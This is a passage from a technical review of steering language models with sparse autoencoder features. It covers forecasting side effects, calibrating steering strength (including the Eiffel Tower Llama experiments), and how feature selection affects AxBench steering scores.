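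Steering each candidate feature in many contexts would show how consistent its effects are, but this takes a lot of compute for an SAE with thousands of features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether statistics that need less compute could predict which features would have fewer side effects. The experiments covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

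For each feature, Duan added the decoder direction, multiplied by 1.0, at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. The feature was very active in some passages and barely active or inactive in others, and some passages were chosen at random. Duan used addition because clamping the feature to the same value in every passage would have turned it down where it was already very active and up everywhere else, so the effects could have had opposite signs.

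Duan measured how consistent each feature's effects were with a score called stability:

stability = average over contexts of cos(Δℓ_i, mean Δℓ)

Here Δℓ_i is the logit change in context i, and mean Δℓ is the average change over all contexts. A second version ignores the sign of each cosine, so it treats opposite effects as consistent. Duan used this absolute version as the main measure when testing the forecasts on new features.

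Stability scores are higher than mean pairwise cosines for the same effects. In the France example, the average change is (−2.33, −2.33), and the three cosines with it are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.99. The stability is therefore 0.80, although C was only 0.47. If all the effects are the same size, the two are related by

stability² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · C

With many contexts, the mean pairwise cosine is roughly the square of the stability score, so a feature that just met FEGA's cosine threshold of 0.80 would have a stability score of about 0.89.

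The other measure is collateral change. Duan ran a second SAE on a later layer and counted how many of a fixed panel of commonly active features changed by more than 0.05. The main version divides this count by the size of the logit change, so that a feature isn't penalised just for having a larger effect.

Duan's count measures how widely the effect of steering spreads, and some of that spread may be desirable. Steering with a feature for bridges should also change later features for bridges, and the count includes them. The count also can't identify unwanted behaviour, such as the higher age bias that Durmus and colleagues found when they steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a gender feature.

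### What the forecasts use

Duan computed several groups of statistics for each feature before steering. Most are on a dashboard already or would be easy to add.

| Statistic | What it measures | On a typical dashboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | The share of contexts in which the feature is active | Yes, as the firing density |
| Activation size | The average, maximum and spread of its activations | Roughly, in the histogram |
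| Co-activation | How many other features are active at the same time, and how often | No, but the same corpus would provide it |
| Decoder crowding | The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, to its nearest decoder directions | Roughly, in the list of similar features |
| Encoder and decoder geometry | The lengths of its two vectors and the angle between them | No, but the SAE's weights provide them |
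| Logit footprint | The size and spread of its scores across the whole vocabulary | Only the highest and lowest scores |

These statistics could plausibly work because a small push changes a later feature roughly in proportion to how much the push overlaps with the direction that feature responds to. A decoder direction with many close neighbours may overlap with more of these directions, so steering along it might cause more side effects.

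Duan combined the statistics in a weighted sum, fitted the weights on four fifths of the features, and forecast the results for the rest, repeating this until every feature had a forecast. The main forecasts left out activation size, because Duan wanted to know whether the other statistics predicted the results better than activation size and firing frequency did. Duan measured accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the features in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

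| Model | Signed stability | Number of later features changed | Average gain over firing frequency alone | Strongest single statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.554 | 0.556 | +0.390 | Decoder crowding, for both stability and collateral change |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | +0.421 | Logit footprint for collateral change, crowding for stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | +0.193 | Encoder length, for signed stability |
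| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | +0.451 | Logit footprint for collateral change, decoder length for stability |

These moderate correlations are strong enough to improve a shortlist of features but not to judge a particular one. Firing frequency alone was almost useless as a predictor for most targets, so a large gain over it isn't a demanding standard. The main forecasts also beat activation size by 0.182 to 0.386 on average.

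Each average gain covers eight targets, but Llama's targets differed from the other models'. Llama's included the overall size of the logit change, which had the largest gain of all (0.761) and isn't a side effect. On the five targets shared by all four models, the average gains are 0.36 for GPT-2, 0.43 for Pythia, 0.15 for Gemma and 0.48 for Llama. The models rank in the same order as they do on all eight targets, so the difference in targets doesn't explain why Llama came first.

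Push size may explain some of Llama's result, though. The decoder directions in the other three SAEs have the same length, but Llama's vary, so multiplying each one by 1.0 gives a larger push for some features than for others. Decoder length had a correlation of 0.727 with the size of the logit change. A larger push would also move more of the later features past the threshold of 0.05.

Duan tested for this kind of explanation by removing the part of the stability scores that effect size and ordinary activation could account for. The forecasts for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama still worked, with correlations of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.37 for signed stability, but Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24. For the absolute version, Gemma's forecasts were no better than guessing even before the adjustment.

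### Choosing features that nobody has steered yet

In a more practical test, Duan checked whether the forecasts could pick good features from a new set. Duan fitted the weights on some features, then ranked others by a combined score that rewarded high stability and low collateral change. The best-scoring features formed a "clean" group and the worst-scoring a "messy" group, with 25 to 32 features in each. Duan chose groups with similar forecast effect sizes and steered their features on passages not used in the fitting.

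| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral change per unit of effect, clean vs messy | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 | Stability only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450 | Collateral change only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281 | Collateral change only |

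These results use the main set of statistics for each model, which for GPT-2 was the encoder and decoder geometry alone. Only GPT-2's clean group was significantly better on both measures. Its advantage in collateral change was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests, and it weakened when Duan doubled the steering strength. Pythia's clean group was more stable but had larger effects than the messy group, despite the attempt to match them.

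In Gemma, the clean group was less stable than the messy group, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The clean group's collateral change was 4% lower than the messy group's but almost identical to a randomly chosen group's (0.433 and 0.434). So the forecasts helped to avoid some bad features but not to find unusually good ones.

The most useful result for collateral change was on Llama, where the clean group had 26% less of it and effect size did not differ. But when Duan repeated the experiment with an SAE four times as wide for the same layer, the clean group was not significantly better on either absolute stability or collateral change. Both differences still favored the clean group, and the forecasts still improved on firing frequency by 0.420. With 25 features per group, the test may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

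Duan also had to steer a few hundred features in each model to fit the weights for these forecasts. The most useful statistic changed from model to model, so someone with a new model or SAE would probably have to do the same. Once fitted, the weights can rank thousands of other features without steering them.

The pushes were also very small. In the tests on new passages, the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering was about 0.007 in Pythia, 0.001 in Gemma, and 0.000 to three decimal places in GPT-2. People who steer usually want to change the text visibly. That takes much larger pushes, and these forecasts might not hold for them.

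### Crowded features may need smaller pushes

A crowded decoder direction may also have an advantage. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) measured how far they had to push each feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. The features were active more often on such prompts than on neutral text and had passed a test similar to Arad and colleagues' output score.

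Crowded features, meaning those with closer neighbours, generally needed a lower steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and the strength required was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and −0.288 and −0.512 at layers 20 and 22 of the 2B model. The relationship disappeared at layer 24 of the 2B model, where many outputs became incoherent, and was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at about −0.2. Khan and colleagues tried only eight strengths, and most features at layer 20 of the 2B model needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Crowding could therefore help to rank features but not to calculate the right strength. Their keyword test also missed over 40% of refusals.

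Their explanation is that pushing a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too. The same overlap could explain why crowded features had more collateral change in GPT-2. Features that are easier to steer may therefore have more side effects, but nobody has shown this trade-off within one model. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, and crowding was not the strongest predictor in Duan's Gemma experiment.

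### Removing a feature and adding one

Hoang and colleagues removed features that were already active, while Duan added features, often where they were inactive, which is closer to how people usually steer. Both used SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found little agreement in direction there.

The table below uses the formula above to put Duan's results on the same scale as FEGA's. The layer counts are worked out from where Duan steered each model.

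| Model | Layers after the push | Stability of the clean group | Approximate mean pairwise cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.22 at most | 0.05 at most |

Even the average for Pythia's clean group would fall just below FEGA's threshold. Gemma's score is close to the minimum, because 256 completely unrelated effects would still have a stability of about 0.06, since each effect is part of the average it is compared with. The table uses signed stability for Gemma, but Llama's figure is absolute stability, which can't be lower than signed stability.

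Steering had much steadier effects in the two models with few layers after the steered one. We would expect this if each later layer lets the rest of the prompt alter the effect further. However, the models also differ in size, training and type of SAE, and four cases are too few to separate these causes. Steering one model at several depths would be a better test.

Some of the disagreement in the larger models may also be noise. The average logit change in Gemma had a length of about 34, or about 0.07 per token over a vocabulary of 256,000. Rounding errors in the model's arithmetic could obscure an effect that small. Rounding errors are a less likely explanation for Hoang and colleagues' results, because removing an active feature can be a much larger change than Duan's push.

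### A clean effect may still be a surprise

Predicting how cleanly a feature will steer is different from predicting what it will make the model write. Chalnev and colleagues' months feature promoted the digits of years. If it did so in every context, its stability would be close to 1, but someone who had read only the highlighted words on its dashboard would still predict the wrong effect every time. A copying feature could do exactly what its dashboard suggests and still have a stability near zero, because the word to copy changes with the prompt.

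*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) divides the causal effect of a small intervention into capacity, responsiveness to a concept and alignment with that concept. In its experiments, predictions based on capacity closely matched the measured KL divergence over a range of steering strengths. But KL divergence doesn't show which tokens become more likely, so someone could accurately predict the size of an effect without knowing its subject.

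Duan's statistics don't cover the subject of the texts that activate a feature. The logit footprint comes from the same scores as the top logits panel, but it omits which tokens have those scores. Two features could therefore have the same footprint even if one's top tokens were forms of "hair" and the other's were unrelated fragments.

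## How does the strength of the push change the result?

Pushing the same feature can leave an answer unchanged, introduce the subject shown on its dashboard, or make the model repeat one letter, depending on the strength of the push. The useful range of strengths is often narrow and varies by prompt.

### The maximum activation as a unit

A push of 8 could be huge for one feature and tiny for another, so people need a scale for each feature. The first example on the dashboard provides one, since it shows the highest activation the feature reached on the corpus. Raising the feature to that value should at least keep it within the range that real text produces.

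Setting a feature to its maximum observed activation is often too weak a push, as Templeton and colleagues found with Claude 3 Sonnet. But at around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The maximum also depends on the corpus, since a larger corpus may contain a higher value. The steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025) takes its maximums from Neuronpedia, while some other methods compute them from the texts used for evaluation.

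A bigger problem is that the maximum doesn't measure the size of the push relative to the rest of the residual stream. The typical length of the residual stream vector varies so much between models that the same multiple of the maximum can be a modest push in one model and an overwhelming push in another.

Some features may not produce a given effect at any strength that people try. Khan and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards refusals at strengths up to 20. At layer 20, 73 of 75 features produced the required ten-point rise, but only 54 of 100 did at layer 36. About 24% of the results at layer 20 were unusable because the text had collapsed.

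### The Eiffel Tower Llama

The most detailed public search for a good strength is an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and feature 21576 at layer 15. The feature's top examples on Neuronpedia are all about the Eiffel Tower, and its maximum activation is 4.77. (Its top logits are no help. They include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", all with scores of about 0.07.)

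Louapre first tried a few strengths by hand. When asked "Who are you?", the model answered at strength 8 that it was a large metal structure, and at 11 it wrote gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11, but at 8 the answer had at most a hint of French food and culture. Strengths above 20 almost always gave gibberish. Louapre had taken a range of five to ten times the feature's maximum activation from Anthropic's work, which would be about 24 to 48, and couldn't explain the difference. One possibility is that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's maximum was a smaller fraction of the residual stream in Claude.

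For a systematic search, Louapre scaled the decoder direction to length 1 and tried strengths up to about the typical length of the residual stream vector, which is around 15 at this layer. At each strength the model answered 50 instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. Louapre combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, as *AxBench* does:

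H = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

H is zero if any rating is zero. An ordinary average would have favoured leaving the model unsteered, because it does almost perfectly on two of the three ratings without steering.

| Strength | Multiple of the maximum | Fraction of the typical vector length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Up to about 1 | Up to a third | Almost the same as no steering |
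| 5 to 10 | About 1 to 2 | A third to two thirds | The tower appears, while fluency and instruction-following drop |
| Above 10 | Above 2 | Above two thirds | Mentions of the tower decline and the text becomes "E E E E E" |

Most of the change came abruptly between strengths of 7 and 9. The best strength was 8.5, which is 1.8 times the maximum activation and a little over half the typical vector length. The curve was noisy, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

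At a strength of 8.5, on a larger set of 400 instructions, the average ratings were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction-following and 0.78 for fluency. The average H was only 0.44, lower than all three. An answer with no zero ratings has an H of at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers must have got a zero on at least one rating. Telling the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response gave an H of 1.67.

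So the example texts correctly predicted what the model would write about, but the maximum activation gave only a rough idea of how hard to push.

### Clamping and extra features

Clamping the feature to 8.5 made the model mention the tower more than adding 8.5 did, and did not harm the other ratings. According to Louapre, *AxBench* found the opposite for Gemma models. *AxBench* also tried clamping only where the activation was below the target, which made no significant difference.

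Adding can overshoot. At a token where the feature is already at 4.77, adding 8.5 brings it to about 13.3, well into the range where Llama's text broke down, while clamping holds it at 8.5. But avoiding the overshoot should mainly help fluency, and the improvement was in the concept rating. Louapre suggests that clamping might overcome other features that suppress the tower. That is hard to reconcile with the usual formula, in which clamping to a value never pushes harder than adding the same value, because the encoder's activations are never negative. The disagreement between the two studies remains unexplained.

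Louapre also reduced repetition by lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 and penalising words the model had already used. This improved fluency without reducing mentions of the tower.

Using more features helped little. Louapre found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers and used an automated search to set strengths for two of them, then for eight. Fluency and instruction-following improved, mentions of the tower fell slightly, and H rose marginally. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination, since such noisy ratings make it easy to miss.

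### Why the useful range ends

Some of this pattern follows from how logits become probabilities. Suppose each unit of push raises the logit of token z by a fixed amount m_z. The log-probability of z then changes at the rate

m_z − m̄

where m̄ is the average of these amounts over the vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than this average. As the push grows, probability moves to the tokens that rise fastest, so the average increases too. Eventually every token loses probability except the fastest.

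In an invented example, a prompt asks for business ideas, and the next token can be "food", "Paris" or "E", the first piece of "Eiffel". Their logits start at 5, 2 and −3, and each unit of push adds 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

| Strength | "food" | "Paris" | "E" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 4 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 6 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 8 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

"Paris" peaks at a strength of 4. If another prompt gave "food" a starting logit of 8, "food" would still have a probability of 84% at that strength, and seeing any change would take a stronger push.

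Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that in a simplified language model, most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall as steering gets stronger, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. This leaves a range of strengths where unrelated tokens are becoming less likely but the output hasn't yet collapsed onto a few tokens. The researchers suggest adapting the strength to each prompt because the peaks shift from prompt to prompt. They report that experiments on eleven language models support the theory. Their steering vectors were differences between average activity on two sets of prompts, not SAE features, but the argument about probabilities doesn't depend on where the vector came from.

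In a real model, the later layers turn these straight lines into curves, and a large push also outweighs the rest of the residual stream. The model's output can then break down in different ways. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some models repeated words, as in "contentment contentment", others became incoherent, and Qwen 2.5 started writing in Chinese.

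### A second voice at another strength

A stronger push may produce a different kind of effect before the text breaks down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that steering one feature at one typical strength fills in only one cell of a grid, where the columns are strengths and the rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions.

One experiment used a Qwen3-1.7B feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer". The feature got this label because its top examples included phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model answered eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", for a total of 96 answers at each steering strength.

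| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by a standard repetition detector | Word variety relative to no steering | Answers free of heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Turning the feature up to +500 produced far fewer disclaimers, though a reader would expect more from its label. The model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition.

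A Gemma 2 2B feature with a similar label gave a cleaner result when the researchers pushed it in the other direction. At −200, the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, with almost no loss of word variety. The share with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, so most answers still had a disclaimer alongside the "we" voice.

The Qwen label may have been part of the problem. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave some of the feature's top examples to two fresh labelling models, both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth rather than "AI self-disclaimer". Someone with that label would have been much less surprised by the contemplative voice. The top examples came from the researchers' own set of answers, not a broad corpus, so a standard dashboard might also have shown signs of the second voice.

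### Checking for breakdown

If a behaviour rises and then falls as the strength increases, the fall can mean that the model has stopped writing sensibly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used two other Qwen features as reference points ("anchors") and measured how often the answers contained words such as "consciousness" and "existence".

| Feature's label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
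| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The art feature's effect rises almost steadily as the push gets stronger, so the procedure doesn't make every feature look as if it changes behaviour halfway. The feature promotes philosophical vocabulary, which its label doesn't mention. At +1000, 88.9% of the metaphysics feature's answers were word loops or jumbled tokens, so its apparent reversal there is no evidence of a second behaviour.

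The standard detector for breakdown flags an answer if it is very short, repeats a word at least six times in a row or contains a long run of one character. It misses text that repeats whole phrases, so it found nothing wrong at +500. The researchers therefore also measured word variety, the number of different words divided by the total, and compared it with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. They chose their cut-off for heavy repetition by inspection and haven't calibrated it against human ratings.

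Judging steered text by how predictable it is to the unsteered model can be misleading, because this favours repetition over a coherent but unexpected voice. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features with a rule that required predictable text, and it flagged one, whose answers were strings such as "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The same rule rejected the contemplative voice. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* also reports that repetitive text from Gemma 3 got good perplexity scores.

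The screen found no more second voices, but this doesn't show that they are rare. In the cells the researchers audited, Qwen was already repeating itself at the strengths that changed its style, and the researchers have not run the screen on Gemma or Llama.

### Three features and random directions

In the second row of the grid, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the Qwen disclaimer feature with two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder about the cosmos. Pushing any one of them to −500 left a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Pushing all three to −500 produced text with the layout of a recipe but invented codes in place of the content, such as "Vc. 100+" after the word "tomato". They conclude that the features can substitute for one another but are jointly necessary for writing with real content.

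Three pushes at once are larger than one, so the researchers compared conditions that distorted the residual stream by about the same amount.

| Condition in Qwen | Strength | Answers with placeholder codes | Flagged by the standard detector | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features together | −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
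| 50 random directions, one at a time | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The random directions rule out the size of the push as an explanation for the placeholder codes, but not for damage in general. Random pushes reduced word variety as much as the philosophy feature did and triggered the standard detector more often. The researchers also tried pushing down five other sets of three features. Every set damaged the text in other ways, but none of the 360 answers had placeholder codes, so pushing down three arbitrary features isn't enough to produce them.

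In Llama 3.1 8B, the matched comparison weakened the case for joint necessity. Pushing three features to −10 triggered the standard detector in 20.8% of answers to practical prompts, compared with none for one feature at −10. Pushing the single feature by the same total amount as all three triggered it in 12.5% and lowered word variety to 0.27, compared with 0.30 for all three. Pushes of that size in random directions triggered it in no answers and left word variety at 0.90. So the direction mattered a great deal in Llama, but most of the apparent difference between one feature and three came from the size of the push.

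"Necessary" is also a strong word for this evidence. The researchers subtracted a fixed vector at every token, whether or not the features were active there. They had chosen the features because they were much more active in introspective answers than in recipes, so ablating them would probably change a recipe very little. The experiment shows that a large push away from all three directions disrupts the recipe, but not that the model normally uses those features to write one.

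### What a fair test of a label needs

Whether a label looks right in a single steering run can depend on the prompt and the strength. At strength 8, someone testing the Eiffel Tower feature would confirm its label with "Who are you?" but might reject it after asking for business ideas. At strength 11, the two results would be reversed. For the Qwen disclaimer feature, a test at −500 weakly supports the label, while a test at +500 contradicts it.

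A fair test therefore covers a range of strengths in both directions, on several prompts. The typical length of the residual stream vector is a better starting scale than the dashboard's maximum, but it depends on which tokens are averaged. In Qwen the average is about 1,577 over the prompt and 840 over the answer, so a push of 500 is about a third of the first and 60% of the second. Pushing by the same amount in random directions shows which changes any push of that size would cause. Measuring word variety, or having people read the answers, can catch answers that mention the right subject only because the model keeps repeating it.

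The coherence requirement can change which results count, so researchers should set it before seeing the results. The main *AxBench* score takes the best result over all strengths with no minimum quality, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). In that paper's tests, raising the minimum rating for fluency and instruction-following from 1.0 to 1.5 out of 2 shrank the gap between methods from 186 to 46 percentage points. The methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. But a strict minimum also eliminates different concepts for different methods, leaving fewer concepts for comparing them, so the paper's main comparison on *AxBench* uses no minimum.

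## Does choosing features by their effect on output make steering work better?

Steering works better with features that have passed a test of their effect on the output, but the improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Most of the evidence comes from *AxBench*, the benchmark whose three ratings Louapre used for the Eiffel Tower model, and from later papers that re-ran it with other features or labels. *AxBench* also tests dashboards, because it checks whether steering with each SAE feature adds the concept in that feature's Neuronpedia label to the text.

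### The benchmark

*AxBench* appeared in January 2025 and covers two layers each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, the researchers sampled 500 labels and scored SAE steering as follows:

1. Take the feature with the chosen label and add its decoder direction while the model answers ten instructions. Repeat this at 14 strengths.
2. Have a language model rate every answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and combine the ratings with a harmonic mean, as Louapre did.
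3. Choose the best strength for the concept on five of the instructions, and report the average score on the other five.

Two answers from a later experiment by Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate the scoring. When they steered with an alcohol feature and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered with a China feature and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0.

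The benchmark compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning, and directions learned from labelled examples. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary answers. The table below gives average results. Detection is the chance that a method scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

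| Method | How it works | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the model's internal vectors | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
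| SAE | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

An answer scores at least 1 if none of its three ratings is zero, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE answers had no zero ratings. For prompting, the share was at least 45%.

The last two rows directly test choosing features by their activations. When the researchers ignored the labels and searched the SAE for the best detector of each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the supervised methods, but steering did not improve. A feature that recognises a concept more accurately is therefore not necessarily better at making the model write about it.

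The labels may also partly explain the low SAE scores. The researchers acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. The detection score of 0.695 shows that many labels didn't even describe well where the features are active, at least on these texts, which included near misses. For the 2B model, the researchers also had to use SAEs trained on the base model, because none existed for the instruction-tuned one.

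### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly partly because nobody had checked whether the chosen features affect the output. They repeated the SAE part of the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B and removed features with low output scores, which measure how much strong steering with a feature promotes its top logits.

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
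| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| All, as the benchmark originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The strictest filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with the new run without a filter. The two- to threefold improvement the paper claims is relative to the benchmark's original results, which were lower. The unfiltered run already scored 1.5 times as high as those results at layer 20 and 2.8 times as high at layer 31. With the strictest filter, the scores were 2.9 and 3.4 times as high.

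Arad and colleagues suggest their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because ratings from an outside language model are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took their instructions for text and maths concepts from other datasets.

The order of the arithmetic also affects the scores. The original benchmark computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages these scores. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test answers, and then take the harmonic mean. If one answer mentions the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 under the original method. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it.

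Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with the benchmark's figures for other methods, although the paper puts them in one table. The paper reports that filtered SAEs beat every other representation-based method at layer 31, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, and reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That percentage compares the filtered SAEs' 0.546 with LoRA's 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at that layer, which would lower the percentage to 87%.

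Filtering also changes which concepts are included in the SAE's average. Each concept in the benchmark has one SAE feature, so removing a feature removes its concept, while the averages for the other methods still cover all 500 concepts. The paper doesn't report how many concepts were left at each threshold.

Filtering out hard concepts can make SAE steering look closer to other methods than it is. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the concepts are easy and half are hard. A trained method scores 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.6, while SAE steering scores 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.3. If a filter removes the hard concepts, the SAE average rises to 0.5, which looks close to the trained method's original 0.6, but the trained method would score 0.9 on the same concepts. Researchers could make the comparison fair by scoring every method on the remaining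 concepts, or by looking for another feature whenever a concept's own feature fails the test.

The drop from 0.373 to 0.338 at layer 20, as the filter gets stricter, also suggests that the averages are noisy.

### Do clearer features steer better?

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored each SAE on interpretability and steering.

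The researchers measured interpretability with a detection test. A language model labelled each feature from 15 short passages and then classified 14 new ones, and the score is the share it classified correctly. Ten of the 14 are random passages, so if the feature is inactive in all ten, a model that always answered "none" would score 71%. To measure steering, the researchers followed the benchmark's procedure with six steering strengths and used each feature's new label as the concept.

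They measured the agreement between the two scores with Kendall's τ. For every pair of SAEs, they checked whether the more interpretable one also had the better steering score. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (share of pairs that agree) − (share of pairs that disagree)

The rank correlation (τ) between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average τ was only 0.165, and its interval included zero. Some of the overall agreement may therefore be due to very sparse SAEs tending to do well on both measures.

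Wang and colleagues tested individual features, which is more relevant to someone choosing from dashboards. When they steered with only the 10% most interpretable features, those with the most accurate labels, the average steering score fell by 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% in Qwen. Choosing features this way was not a good way to find ones that steer well.

However, the steering score also depends on how easy a label is to satisfy. One feature in Gemma 2 2B, labeled "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions", has an interpretability score of 1.00 and a steering score of 0. Another, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", scores 0.57 for interpretability and 1.32 for steering. In the paper's example for this feature, the steered model writes about The Body Shop planning to open a branch. Almost any passage contains words for actions,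 so a judge could find this concept in text that the feature had barely changed. The symbol pi would be much harder to work into an answer about holidays.

This could make precise labels look worse for steering than vague ones. Rating the unsteered answers for the same concept would show how much of each score came from the steering.

### Choosing by a change in confidence

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing features with Δ Token Confidence, their measure of how far a push changes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They used only the top token, which worked best in tests on two of the models:

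ΔC = −log p(top token with the push) + log p(top token without it)

If steering raises the highest token probability from 0.30 to 0.60, ΔC is −0.69. If steering lowers it from 0.30 to 0.15, ΔC is +0.69. Both count as large effects, so the researchers took features from both ends of the ranking. They used the prompt "From my experience," and multiplied the feature's activation by ten. If they literally multiplied it, a feature that is inactive on that prompt would not change, which may be one reason so many features had changes near zero.

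| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selection methods raised the average steering score considerably. According to the abstract, Δ Token Confidence improves steering by 52.52% compared with the output score, but that is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over the baseline. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, selecting by Δ Token Confidence raised the steering score 146% above the baseline and selecting by output score raised it 75%, a gap of 71 points. Across the three models, steering scores were 41%, 37% and 13% higher with Δ Token Confidence than with the output score. Δ Token Confidence did worse in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, most clearly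 for one design in Gemma 2 9B, where it led to a steering score of 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score.

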